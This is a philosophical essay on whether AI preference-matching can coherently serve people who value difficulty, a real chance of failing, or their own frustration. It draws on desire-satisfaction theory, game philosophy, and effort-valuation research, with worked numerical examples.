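# Can an AI coherently aim to satisfy people's values when some people value being frustrated?

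## What it means for an AI to satisfy people's values

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values. People in the field often define this in terms of preferences, so that a well-aligned AI does for people what they would most like it to do. One objection to this aim is that it is not obvious how an AI could satisfy some people's values. Many people want challenge and struggle, or a real chance of failing, and a few want their own desires to go unmet.

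Suppose a climber wants to reach a certain summit, wants the climb to be hard, and wants no one to be able to lift her to the top. Suppose also that an AI far more capable than any person aims to give her what she wants. If it lifts her to the summit, she doesn't get her hard climb. If it leaves her alone, she may get the hard climb, and perhaps the summit too, but the AI could still have lifted her. Its existence therefore frustrates her third wish before she starts climbing.

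Climbers somewhat like her are common. Ebert and Robertson (2013), in *A Plea for Risk*, write that danger is part of the attraction for many mountaineers, and argue that mountaineering may be worth doing partly because of its risks. They also cite doctoral research by Nina Lockwood, who found that risk was an important part of climbers' motivation but not the main one. The economist George Loewenstein (1999), in *Because It Is There*, presented mountaineering as a challenge for utility theory, the standard account of choice as the pursuit of preferred outcomes. Whether the climber is also a problem for AI depends a good deal on what "satisfy" and "value" mean.

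### Desires, preferences and values

A desire is always a desire that something be the case. A climber may desire, for example, that she reach the summit or that the route be hard. Her desire is satisfied if that is the case and frustrated if it isn't. Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that, on the standard view, she need not know that her desire is satisfied or feel anything about it.

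According to one family of theories of desire described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about, other things being equal. A person can therefore fail to act on a desire because she desires something else more. The climber who walks past the cable car can still want the summit, because she wants a hard climb more than she wants to reach the top.

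Desire theorists count only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, gives the example of wanting to turn on a CD player only to hear the Pixies. Hearing the band benefits him, but turning on the player adds no further benefit. This restriction excludes some people who only seem to value difficulty. If the climber wants a hard route only to impress her friends, an AI could help her impress them some other way. The objection therefore applies only if some people want difficulty for its own sake, and it seems safe to say that some do.

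The climber prefers the north face to the cable car. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call preference a "thin" concept because it only orders two options. The ordering can be read as a disposition to choose one option, as liking it more, or as a considered judgment that it is better, but none of these readings includes the reason. Someone terrified of cable cars has the same preference as the climber, though the two may choose differently if they are also offered a helicopter.

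A value is something a person cares about for its own sake. It gives rise to her desires and preferences and supplies the reason for them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a system with access only to the preferences will probably be bad at predicting what a person would endorse when the options are new. The climber's helicopter is a small example of this.

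### The simple desire-satisfaction theory

The desire-satisfaction theory is a theory of wellbeing, that is, of how well a person's life goes for that person. Heathwood states its simplest version in three parts. Every satisfied basic desire is good in itself for the person who has it, and every frustrated one is bad. How good or bad depends on the intensity of the desire. And the welfare level of a life, or of any stretch of it, is the sum:

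$$W = \sum_{i \in S} d_i \; - \sum_{j \in F} d_j$$

Here $S$ is the set of satisfied desires, $F$ is the set of frustrated ones, and $d$ is the intensity of each desire. A person is badly off when $W$ is below zero.

Suppose the climber wants to reach the summit (intensity 8), wants the climb to be hard (intensity 5), and wants no one around who could lift her (intensity 3). If she climbs the hard route to the top with no such helper around, she scores 8 + 5 + 3 = 16. If she makes the same climb while an AI that could lift her stands by, she scores 8 + 5 − 3 = 10. If the AI lifts her, she scores 8 − 5 − 3 = 0. If she tries the hard route and fails with the AI standing by, she scores −8 + 5 − 3 = −6. The formula doesn't restrict what a desire can be for, so a desire for difficulty counts in the same way as any other.

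On Heathwood's theory, a desire is satisfied only if the person gets what they want while they still want it. If someone wants fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer cares, his desire has not been satisfied. Likewise, if a climber wants to be standing on the summit now, and wants this all the way up, that desire is frustrated all the way up.

The other detail is the summing of satisfactions. Some desire theorists do not add them up, and ask instead which whole life the person most wants to lead. Heathwood recounts a well-known reason for this from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit offers to inject you with an addictive drug, so that you will wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose, and he will supply the doses free. By the sum, you should accept, because you would satisfy a strong desire every day. Parfit thinks that few people would accept. A person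 can therefore prefer a life that contains less satisfaction of her preferences, because that preference is about her life as a whole and the satisfactions are only parts of it. The climber may well be such a person, and might turn down an easier life even if it scored higher on the sum.

A popular variant counts the desires people would have if they were fully informed, rather than the desires they actually have. Heathwood traces the idea to Henry Sidgwick and illustrates it with a slice of cherry pie that he badly wants, not knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. If he knew, he would presumably not want it, so on the informed-desire theory eating it does him no good. Heathwood thinks the simple theory, which counts actual desires, can explain the case without this change. On that theory, eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad for him overall, because the illness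 frustrates so many of his other desires.

Appealing to informed desires also raises problems. James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he were perfectly informed, but that this is no reason to give him caviar now, when he hasn't acquired the taste. A common reply is to ask what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed one, but the informed self might look down on the actual one and wish him ill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* takes the stricter view that, under a desire theory, a thing benefits a person only if she actually desires it.

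There is little reason to expect full information to rid people of the desire to struggle or to be frustrated. A climber can know everything about frostbite and still want to climb the north face. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) draws on David Hume to make the general point that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself.

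### Being satisfied and feeling satisfied

Perhaps the AI could give the climber only the feeling of a hard and uncertain ascent. The classic case against this is the thought experiment in *The Experience Machine* (Nozick, 1974). The machine stimulates your brain so that you seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank with electrodes attached. You choose the experiences beforehand, and once inside you do not know that you are in the machine. Nozick thinks that we would not plug in for life, partly because we want to do certain things, not just have the experience of doing them.

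The climber in the tank feels satisfied, but according to the desire theory her desire is frustrated, because she wanted to reach the summit and she is in a tank. Conversely, if she reaches the true summit in a whiteout and goes home thinking she stopped short, her desire is satisfied even though she feels only disappointment.

Not every desire theorist accepts that such a success benefits her. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a version of desire theory that counts a satisfied desire as a benefit only if the person is aware that she has the desire and that it is satisfied. Even on this version, a person in the tank does not benefit from merely believing that she has reached the top, because nobody can be aware of something that isn't true.

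In a later discussion (1989), Nozick adds an optional random device to the machine so that its programme can include uncertainty. This would not help the climber much, because although her experiences would be unpredictable and she might sometimes seem to fail, she would still not be on a mountain.

Nozick also imagines a "result machine", which produces in the real world any result that you would have produced. It gets much less attention than his experience machine, but it is more like a very capable AI. If you use it to produce a novel, the novel really exists. Nozick is disturbed that all these machines live our lives for us. An AI that lifts the climber to the summit is a result machine that produces only that result, and she can't object that the summit is fake.

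Nozick says explicitly that contact with reality is important whether or not we desire it, and that we desire it because it is important, so he does not conclude that what matters is getting what we desire. A desire theorist can still use his example without accepting this explanation, because the example only has to show that people want some things besides experiences, and Nozick agrees that it does.

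### Preference matching as a goal for an AI

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual goal clearly, though they criticise it and would rather align an AI with norms suited to its social role. Under that goal, an AI that serves one person acts to maximise the satisfaction of that person's preferences, which they call preference matching. An AI that serves many people acts to maximise the satisfaction of everyone's preferences combined, which they call preference aggregation.

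Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as the dominant view in practice, and see it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's stated preferences, fit a model that predicts those preferences as a numerical reward, and train the AI to score well on it. These judgments are mostly narrow, such as how well a reply follows an instruction, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that we can learn much from them about what anyone wants across her whole life. The climber poses little problem for a chatbot of that kind, but she does pose one for the ambitious version of the goal, in which an AI with very broad powers looks after everything a person cares about.

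Preference matching is also only one of several things that people mean by alignment. Gabriel separates six possible targets, and the climber gets different treatment under each of them:

- Instructions. She says "get me to the top", and an AI that takes her at her word picks her up and puts her there. Gabriel's own example of this sort of literalism is King Midas.
- Expressed intentions. The AI works out that she meant by climbing.
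- Revealed preferences. The AI studies what she has done before, which includes walking past a good many cable cars.
- Informed preferences. The AI asks what she would want if she were rational and knew the facts. If there is loose rock on the north face, that might be an equally hard route somewhere else.
- Interests. The AI does what is objectively good for her. Gabriel's examples of such goods include physical health and security, and also autonomy, so it might help her up the mountain or try to keep her off it.
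- Values, by which Gabriel means moral values. The AI does what it morally ought to do, as she or her society defines that. A love of hard climbs is not a moral belief, so this target may have nothing to say about it.

Preference matching includes versions based on revealed preferences and on informed preferences. Both seem to respect the climber's wish for a hard route, but trying to respect all her wishes together might fail.

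The desire-satisfaction theory is about what makes a life go well for the person living it, while preference matching is about what an AI should do. They are easy to confuse because both involve satisfying what people want. Heathwood stresses this difference when he considers a terrorist who wants nothing more than to see children suffer, and who gets what he wants. The desire theory implies that this man is well off, but not that his being well off is a good thing or that anybody should help him, because a theory of welfare alone implies nothing about what we morally ought to do.

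Getting from a theory of wellbeing to a goal for an AI requires a further premise, such as the utilitarian one that the right act is whichever produces the most wellbeing overall. Someone could also favor preference matching without any theory of wellbeing, simply because she thinks people should get to decide.

The theory and the goal can also conflict. In another of Parfit's cases, he meets a stranger who is thought to have a fatal disease and strongly wants the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. An AI that matched Parfit's preferences would have had reason to cure the stranger. The simple theory counts the cure as a benefit to Parfit, but he thinks it implausible that it made his own life any better. Heathwood notes that in cases of self-sacrifice, a person can knowingly prefer an outcome in which fewer of her own desires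 are satisfied. An AI that matches her preferences will then not maximise her welfare.

Even if some strange desire produces a contradiction in the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare, an AI's goal is not necessarily contradictory, because the goal may not be defined in terms of welfare. A consistent theory of welfare would also not guarantee a workable goal.

### Three kinds of value, and three ways a goal could fail

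"She doesn't want it to be easy" could describe several different people. One wants difficulty, like a climber who picks the north face over the cable car because she wants a demanding climb.

A wish for no guarantee differs from a wish for difficulty. It is met only if the satisfaction of some other value is not assured in advance. An AI guarantees an outcome when it would bring the outcome about, so far as it has the power, regardless of what the person does or how luck falls. The climber's wish that no one be able to lift her is a wish of this kind. Taken literally, it is stronger, because an AI that could lift her but never would guarantees her nothing and still leaves her wish unmet. Difficulty and the lack of a guarantee often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Playing the lottery takes no effort, yet winning is not guaranteed. A brutal climb is still difficult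 when a helper will haul the climber up the last stretch if she fails, even though she is assured of reaching the summit.

Other people want their desires to be frustrated. Heathwood discusses a man, borrowed from Richard Kraut, who feels so guilty about past crimes that he punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. He wants to be badly off, which on the simple theory amounts to a self-frustrating desire that his desires go unsatisfied on balance. He differs from the climber in what would disappoint him. He would be disappointed if the job turned out to be delightful, whereas she would be disappointed if a storm turned her back below the summit, because she wanted a chance of failing but did not want to fail.

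For the objection to show that satisfying such people is an incoherent goal, there has to be some way in which the goal breaks down. A goal is coherent if it meets these conditions:

- Reachability: the goal could be fully reached in some possible situation.
- Verdict: the goal gives a definite answer in every situation.
- Pursuit: trying to reach the goal does not in itself defeat it.

Reachability is a demanding condition if "fully" means that every desire is satisfied. Someone who wants to be in both Paris and Rome tonight fails it, but nobody thinks this makes her impossible to help. An AI that maximises can look for the best available outcome. So a failure of reachability is worrying mainly when it leaves "the best available outcome" without a clear meaning, and whether it does is a question about verdicts.

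A goal can fail the verdict test by implying no verdict or contradictory ones. The first failure is fairly ordinary. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe "preferential gaps", in which a person neither prefers one option to another nor rates them as equal. In their example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. Preference matching doesn't determine what an AI should do there, but the AI might reasonably ask the person or leave the choice to them. Contradictory verdicts would be much worse, because asking the person won't help if the goal implies both that their desire is satisfied and that it isn't.

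The pursuit test has a precedent in the paradox of hedonism, the observation that pleasure is best pursued indirectly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who consciously tries to maximise her own pleasure can't lose herself in the reading or the games that would have given it to her. Pleasure is possible for her, and there is no doubt about whether she has it, but aiming at it gets in the way.

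Wanting difficulty appears to threaten reachability. While the climber is struggling, she has not reached the summit, and once she reaches it, the struggle is over, so there seems to be no moment when she has everything she wants. Wanting difficulty may also make pursuit harder, because each bit of help towards the top seems to remove some of the difficulty.

The climber's wish that her success not be guaranteed seems to be a more serious problem for pursuit. An AI that aims to satisfy all her values will try to make sure she reaches the summit, and the more reliably it can do that, the less doubt there is about the outcome. If it also tries to make sure there is doubt, it seems to be working against itself.

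Self-frustrating desires appear to raise two problems. The first is that no situation may contain everything a person wants. Suppose she wants all her other desires to go unsatisfied. If an AI satisfies those others, it frustrates this one, and if it satisfies this one, it has to frustrate the rest. That may still be no worse than an ordinary conflict between desires, such as wanting to be in Paris and in Rome at the same time. The second problem is more serious, because it affects whether we can consistently say how well off someone is. For some people who want to be badly off, the desire-satisfaction theory implies that they are badly off if and only if they are not, a result known as the paradox of desire.

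## Wanting difficulty and the chance of failing

The climber turns down the cable car because she wants a challenge, but "a challenge" can mean several things, and an AI would need to know which she wants. Philosophical work on games and achievement is useful here, though most of it was not written with AI in mind.

### Choosing the harder way

Suits (2005), in *The Grasshopper*, a book first published in 1978, defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts, and golf has all of them:

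- The prelusory goal is a state of affairs that anyone could describe without mentioning the game. In golf, it is that the ball is in the hole.
- The lusory means are the ways of reaching the goal that the rules permit, such as hitting the ball with a club.
- The constitutive rules forbid more efficient means in favour of less efficient ones. A golfer may not pick up the ball and carry it.
- The lusory attitude is the player's acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible.

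In a passage that The Marginalian (2026) reprints, Suits points out that winning, unlike the prelusory goal, makes sense only in terms of a particular game. Someone who drops the ball into the hole by hand has reached the prelusory goal but not won anything. The climber is in the same position if an AI lifts her to the summit.

Suits contrasts games with what he calls technical activity, in which a person values some end and therefore takes the most efficient route to it. A golfer wants the ban on carrying the ball because she wants to play golf, and there would be no golf without the ban. An article in the New Statesman (2019) adds that players accept the rules because they want the challenge of a goal that the rules make harder to reach, as with a mountain climber who would refuse a helicopter ride.

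Wanting difficulty is a stronger condition than accepting inefficient means, the condition in the four-part definition. People who play snakes and ladders accept an inefficient way of getting a counter to the last square, but the dice decide everything, so there is no challenge to meet.

Whether an obstacle is unnecessary depends on the alternatives available. Most people once had to walk to the next town, but for someone with a car the walk is a hobby. A very capable AI would make many more obstacles unnecessary, and people who still wanted to overcome them would be playing games in roughly Suits's sense. Suits thinks game-playing is central to the ideal of human existence.

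### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

In *Games*, Nguyen (2020) distinguishes achievement play from striving play. An achievement player wants to win, either for its own sake or for something that winning brings, such as money. A striving player takes on the goal of winning in order to have the struggle. The Philosophers' Magazine explains that, for her, the win is a means to the struggle. An achievement player might take lessons to get ahead of her usual opponent, while a striving player could have a reason not to if the lessons would make their matches one-sided.

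The striving player still has to try to win, because there is not much of a struggle if she doesn't care. Nguyen calls winning a disposable end because the player adopts it voluntarily, wants it for its own sake during the game, and drops it afterwards. On the simple desire-satisfaction theory, losing frustrates one of her desires even if the game was exactly what she had hoped for. An AI that studied only her moves would conclude that she wanted to win. If it told her the best move every turn, it would satisfy that desire but remove the struggle she plays for.

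Nguyen thinks much of the value of games lies in aesthetic experiences of one's own agency, such as finding an elegant solution under pressure. An AI could fairly easily satisfy someone who wanted only the experience, since a convincing imitation of a struggle might be enough. Other people want the struggle to be real, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI.

In *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines a future in which machines do all the work and people play computer games. The games take effort, so programmers write other programs to help with the hard parts, until everyone is staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". He proposes that people get rid of low-quality work to make room for high-quality work, and look for goals that are good to pursue as well as to satisfy. In a race, he writes, it matters that the other runners are real, that you run with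 your own skill and willpower, and that you have "a real chance to win or lose".

Yudkowsky makes an exception for goals like curing cancer. He thinks that if you had worked on a cure for twenty years and an alien superintelligence offered you one for thirty dollars, you should take it, because even one patient's suffering outweighs any fun you might have finding the cure yourself. Suits would call working on a cure a technical activity. A reader commented on the post that an extraordinarily efficient method counts as an invention in the real world but as cheating in a game.

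### Difficulty and competence

In *Achievement* (2015), Gwen Bradford asks what marathons, novels and soufflés have in common. Bradford (2016) summarises her answer in *Featured Philosop-her*, where she says that an achievement is a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. The product can be worthless. She thinks that being on top of a mountain, for example, has no value in itself. But the process has to be difficult for the person doing it. Tying shoelaces is not an achievement for most people, though it is for a man with one arm. Reaching the summit of Everest by helicopter is hardly an achievement for anyone.

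The competence requirement excludes people who work very hard but are confused about what they are doing and succeed by accident. It still allows some luck. Bradford counts both the development of penicillin and a win against many skilled competitors as achievements, even though the winner was unlikely to win.

She is a perfectionist in the philosophical sense, meaning that she thinks a good life consists in exercising characteristically human capacities. Difficult activity exercises the will and competent activity exercises reason, so on her view achievement is good whether or not anyone wants it. On a desire theory, achievements benefit only the people who want them.

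But Bradford does offer some evidence about what people want. She points out that people bake bread and brew beer when they could easily buy better versions, and she argues that what people choose to do in their leisure time indicates what they think is worth doing for its own sake. She is answering the objection that her theory seems to imply that washing all your clothes with a washboard would be a valuable achievement, which sounds absurd. She adds that most of us have better things to do than the laundry.

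Bradford measures difficulty by effort, which other philosophers dispute. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, argues that the effort account captures something important about achievement but is inadequate as an account of difficulty. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that the account gives the wrong results for some central achievements because it focuses on the will, when other capacities can matter as much. A poet who writes brilliantly without strain seems to have achieved something. It therefore seems best to treat effort and skill as separate things a person might want.

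### Four things that "a challenge" can mean

Besides effort and skill, people who want a challenge may want a real chance of failing and a result that depends on them. According to Yudkowsky, whether the chance is real depends on whether some outside process has chosen the winner, not on whether physics is deterministic. Here, a result depends on a person if it would not have happened without what she did.

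Each of these can occur without the other three, as the first four cases in the table show.

| Case | Effort | Skill | Chance of failing | Depends on her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She pedals an exercise bike in front of a film of a ride, which plays at the same speed regardless | Yes | No | No | No |
| A virtuoso plays with ease on a mechanical piano that would sound the right notes anyway | No | Yes | No | No |
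| She holds a raffle ticket that a friend gave her | No | No | Yes | No |
| She presses a button marked "Win" | No | No | No | Yes |
| A grandmaster beats a beginner at chess | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| She digs a long ditch with no deadline | Yes | Little | Only if she gives up | Yes |
| She makes a brutal climb, and a helper will haul her up if she fails | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The climber probably wouldn't care for any of the first four. The easy win over a beginner would not satisfy her either, although it takes skill and is the grandmaster's own doing. Winning a raffle resembles what she wants only in being uncertain.

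She also wants the four things together, in one activity. If she had a separate desire for each, an AI could satisfy all four by giving her the exercise bike, the mechanical piano, a raffle ticket and a button at different times of day, and she would still have had no challenge. The AI should therefore count a single desire for a climb with all four features, or with however many of them she cares about.

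The brutal climb with a helper is a harder case. Suppose she reaches the top without the helper stepping in. On Bradford's account this looks like a full achievement, because the climb was difficult and her own competent climbing got her to the top. Neither condition requires that she could have failed, so both are met even though the helper would have got her there anyway. Some climbers would be content with that, and some would feel that the helper had taken something away from them.

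An AI can therefore guarantee a result for a person who wants only effort, or effort and skill. For example, it can make sure that a climber eventually reaches the top while still letting her do all the climbing. It can't guarantee a result for someone who wants a real chance of failing, or who wants the result to depend on her, because a guaranteed result happens whatever she does.

### Evidence that people value effort

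Hobbies suggest that people sometimes want difficulty, but most psychological models treat effort as a drawback. *The Effort Paradox* (Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola, 2018) reviews evidence that humans and other animals avoid effort but also value it. Rats typically learn to avoid the more demanding arm of a maze when the rewards are equal, and people often accept a smaller reward to avoid effort. But rats also value food more when it follows hard work than when the same food follows easy work, and some people seek out mentally demanding tasks and enjoy them.

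Inzlicht and colleagues separate two ways in which effort could add value. They write the expected value of making an effort $e$ as

$$EV(e) = \sum_i P(o_i \mid e)\,V(o_i) + V(e)$$

where $P(o_i \mid e)$ is the probability of outcome $o_i$ given that effort, and $V$ is value. One possibility is that effort magnifies the value of the outcome, so that $V(o_i)$ becomes $V(o_i)(1 + w e)$, with $w$ standing for how much the person weighs effort. Winning is then sweeter after hard work and losing is more bitter. The other possibility is that effort brings a reward of its own, so that $V(e)$ is that reward minus the cost of the effort. A person gets this reward even if she fails.

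Only the second possibility means valuing the work itself, and there is less evidence for it. Seven of the twelve theories and phenomena that Inzlicht and colleagues list concern only the product of effort, and in all seven the value appears after the work is over. There are reports of mountaineers and endurance athletes who value their sport because it is demanding, but Inzlicht and colleagues describe these reports as anecdotal.

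The best-known experiments on the product are in *The IKEA Effect* (Norton, Mochon and Ariely, 2012). In one, 52 students were told either to assemble a plain storage box or to inspect one that was already assembled. Each student then bid for the box under rules that gave them a reason to bid what it was worth to them. Builders bid $0.78 on average and non-builders $0.48, a difference of a little under 0.6 standard deviations. Builders also liked the box more, rating it 3.81 on a seven-point scale against 2.50, a difference of about one standard deviation.

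In an origami experiment with 106 participants, people bid an average of 23 cents for the frog or crane they had folded. Other people bid 5 cents for the same objects and 27 cents for ones that experts had made. In another experiment, 118 students worked in pairs with small Lego sets. Students who built a set bid about twice as much for it as for their partner's set, but when they built a set and then took it apart, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Norton and colleagues found that the effect also dissipated when people failed to finish, and they conclude that labour adds value only when people complete the task successfully.

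None of this shows that anyone wanted to assemble a box. The experimenters decided who would build, and the bids measured what people would pay for the result. A student could bid 30 cents more for a box she had built and still have been willing to pay a dollar to avoid building it. Some explanations of the wider pattern require the work to be unpleasant. Inzlicht and colleagues describe the contrast account, in which effort puts an animal in a bad state and the reward seems better by comparison.

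Later studies mostly support the effect but don't close this gap. *The IKEA Effect. A Conceptual Replication* (2017) reports that the effect is robust and attributes it to a feeling of ownership, which is again a feeling about the product. In *The Influence of Collaboration and Culture on the IKEA Effect*, more than 120 British and Indian children valued a toy monster an average of 1.06 points more after building it, while their valuation of an identical monster they had not built fell by 0.27. This difference explained about 19% of the variance left over by other factors, a large effect. It didn't vary significantly with whether the children built alone or with others, so the extra value does not seem to depend on doing all the work oneself.

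*Visualizing the IKEA effect*, a brain-imaging study that began with 30 Japanese students, is of little use as a replication because the experimenters dropped four students for not showing the effect.

Studies of what people choose are more relevant. *The role of objective and subjective effort costs in voluntary task choice* reports two experiments in which people chose repeatedly between an easy and a difficult task. Overall, they strongly preferred the easy one. Some participants sometimes chose the difficult task, especially when the prospect of reward increased, and how much longer it took them helped predict this choice. So a person who picks the harder task may just not find it much harder.

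There is also evidence that people differ in how they feel about effort. The preprint *Meaningfulness of Effort* reports five studies with 3,323 participants, including students and military veterans, and finds that the tendency to derive meaning from effort is a stable trait, closely related to industriousness and distinct from enjoying thinking. Campbell, Depow and colleagues (2025) examined effort in leisure in *Effortful leisure is a source of meaning in everyday life*, which covers five studies with 2,569 participants. Finding effort meaningful is closer to wanting it than overbidding for a box is, though a person can find something meaningful and still be glad when it is over.

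Inzlicht and colleagues report that people are less likely to take part in an effortful charity fundraiser when there is an obvious effortless way to raise money for the same cause. They suggest that effort feels meaningless when an easy alternative is available. A very capable AI would provide one nearly all the time, which could make the climber's effort feel meaningless too. But fundraising is a technical activity, and the money matters more than how anyone raises it. Golfers, by contrast, play even though they could always carry the ball to the hole. The finding may therefore apply to work that people do for its results and not to challenges that they choose for their own sake. This is a guess, since the fundraising studies did not test it.

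### When a setback is part of what someone wants

The evidence makes it likely that some people want difficulty for its own sake, and that this can include wanting setbacks. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post wrote that to have significant fun with a game, they had to fail repeatedly before getting good at it, and that the possibility of failure alone was not enough.

The climber again wants to reach the summit (intensity 8) and to have a hard climb (intensity 5). One move is very difficult, and each time she tries it, she wants to get past it on that attempt (intensity 1). She falls off three times, succeeds on the fourth attempt and reaches the summit. If we leave aside her wish that no one be able to lift her, she scores 8 + 5 − 3 + 1 = 11. If an AI instead cuts a step in the rock so that she gets past at once and the route is no longer hard, she avoids the three frustrated desires but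 is worse off, because she scores only 8 − 5 + 1 = 4.

The result depends on the numbers. If she hated falling, so that each attempt had an intensity of 4, the hard route would give her 8 + 5 − 12 + 4 = 5 and the step would give her 8 − 5 + 4 = 7. She would then be better off with the step, even though she wants a hard climb as much as before.

In both versions, she wants the climb on the whole, and she puts up with the falls, or even welcomes them, as part of it. This is an ordinary conflict between a smaller desire and a larger one, not a desire to have her desires frustrated as such. An AI might find it hard to learn how strong each desire is, but once it knows, the goal of satisfying her desires determines what it should do about the step.

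## How preferences can cover the way a result is reached

We can count the climber's falls and her reaching the summit separately in a sum, because she can want or not want each one separately. Wanting to win by one's own effort is harder to count this way because it is a process value, a preference that is partly about how a result comes about. An AI that records only which results a person prefers will miss it. Anyone who wants an AI to satisfy preferences therefore has to explain how a preference can be about more than a result.

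### Ranking whole histories

Suppose a woman is about to play the final of a chess tournament, and an AI aims to satisfy her preferences. If the AI ranks only end states, it considers only whether she ends up with the trophy, so it should get her the trophy by the most reliable means, which might be paying her opponent to stay at home.

The AI could instead rank whole histories, which are complete accounts of what happens from beginning to end. Suppose she values them as follows:

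| History | Value to her |
|---|---|
| She wins unaided | 10 |
| She wins after the AI coaches her | 8 |
| She tries and fails, with or without coaching | 4 |
| The AI pays her opponent to withdraw, and she wins | 1 |

Three of these histories end with her holding the trophy, but she values them very differently, and she would rather lose than win by the last method. Her preferences are consistent because she is ranking four different histories, much as Suits's golfer ranks holing the ball with a club above dropping it in by hand.

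If the AI leaves her alone, her chance of winning is 0.4. If it coaches her, her chance is 0.7. The expected values are

$$\text{alone: } 0.4 \times 10 + 0.6 \times 4 = 6.4$$

$$\text{coached: } 0.7 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 4 = 6.8$$

Paying off the opponent gives her a value of 1 for certain, which is less than the expected value of coaching. An AI that maximises the satisfaction of her preferences will therefore coach her, even though paying off the opponent is the only option that makes a win certain.

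More generally, if $p$ is her chance of winning alone and $q$ is her chance with coaching, leaving her alone is worth $4 + 6p$ and coaching her is worth $4 + 4q$. The AI should coach her only if $q$ is more than one and a half times $p$. With $p$ at 0.4, coaching has to raise her chance above 0.6. If coaching raised it only to 0.55, coaching would be worth 6.2 and leaving her alone 6.4, so the AI should leave her alone even though she would be less likely to win.

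The answer also depends on how much she minds being helped. If a coached win were worth 7 to her instead of 8, coaching would be worth 6.1 and the AI should again leave her alone. An AI could easily misjudge that value by one point. Coaching her secretly wouldn't solve the problem, because the win would still be coached.

In this example, doing without help adds 2 to the value of a win and nothing to the value of a loss. A separate desire to do without help couldn't have this effect, because it would add the same value whether she won or lost. As with the climber's challenge, she needs a single desire for the combination of winning and doing without help.

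The table gives an unaided win a value of 10 however likely that win was, so it leaves out the preferences of a player who cares about the odds themselves as well as what happens.

### What someone means by "I want to win"

The player would probably just say that she wants to win, without listing the ways of winning she has in mind. Philosophers disagree about what kind of desire someone reports by saying this.

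Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, argue that a person can want something without having a desire that just any way of getting it would satisfy. Their example is Millie, who is eating a cookie and wants to drink some milk. The only milk in the refrigerator has gone bad, and she has no inclination to drink it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

- If someone has a desire that is satisfied whenever a certain thing happens, she is disposed to do what she believes will make that thing happen.
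- Millie believes that she can drink milk by drinking the spoiled milk, but she is not disposed to do so.
- She therefore has no desire that is satisfied whenever she drinks milk, although she does want to drink milk.

Millie can want milk and also want it to be fresh, so she doesn't have to take back her claim that she wants to drink milk, even if someone objects that she only wants fresh milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown contrast her with a woman who lives just outside Paris and says at a party that she lives in Paris. That woman is speaking loosely and has to take it back if someone presses her.

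Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the standard view that a desire is satisfied if and only if its content is true. On this account, it is a mistake to assume that the words someone uses to express a desire give its full content. For example, Jamie says he wants a Persian rug, meaning one for his living room, and his mother gives him one to hang on the wall. His desire is not satisfied, because he did not want just any Persian rug.

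On both accounts, the chess player who wants to win doesn't get what she wanted if the AI pays off her opponent. The accounts differ over whether the restriction on how she wins belongs to the content of her desire or only to the conditions under which it is satisfied. A ranking of histories can represent the restriction either way.

Learning the restriction is a practical problem on either account. Farokhi Kakesh imagines asking Jamie whether he would want a stolen rug, or one that gave his family a fatal skin disease, and notes that such questions could go on indefinitely. The AI can't ask the chess player about every possible way of winning, so it has to infer most of her ranking from context, including her choice to enter a tournament when she could have bought a trophy.

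### Wanting something only if a condition holds

People sometimes want a thing only on a certain condition. I may want ice cream this evening if I still feel like it then. If I don't feel like it and don't have any, my desire seems neither satisfied nor frustrated.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley proposed in 2008 that a desire relates a person to two propositions, its object and its condition. If the condition is true, the desire is satisfied when the object is true and frustrated when it is false. If the condition is false, the desire is cancelled. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, gives their comparison with a conditional bet. If the bet's condition isn't met, the bet is off and nobody wins or loses. An ordinary desire has a condition that is trivially true.

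Suppose an athlete wants a medal only if she has earned it, and that her desire has an intensity of 6. There are at least four ways to represent what she wants, and they give different scores on the simple theory's sum:

| What happens | She wants the medal | She wants to earn the medal and have it | She wants it to be true that if she earns the medal, she has it | She wants the medal, on condition that she earns it |
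|---|---|---|---|---|
| She earns it and gets it | +6 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| She earns it but officials withhold it | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |
| She doesn't earn it, and an AI hands her one | +6 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| She doesn't earn it and gets none | −6 | −6 | +6 | 0 |

The first representation is wrong for her because it rewards the AI for handing her a medal. The third would let the AI satisfy her desire by making sure she never competes, because in logic "if she earns it, she has it" usually counts as true whenever she doesn't earn it. Cancelling avoids this because a cancelled desire adds nothing to the sum.

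Choosing between the second and the fourth is harder. *Desires with Presuppositions* discusses someone who wants tea on the condition that there is sugar, and argues that this is more plausibly an ordinary desire for tea and sugar, which a lack of sugar thwarts rather than cancels. The post's proposed test is whether going without the thing is in some sense bad from the person's own point of view.

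By this test, most athletes who train for a medal have the second kind of desire, because they mind not earning one. The fourth kind better fits a casual runner who enters a race for the exercise. She would want her medal if she earned one, but she loses nothing if she finishes fortieth.

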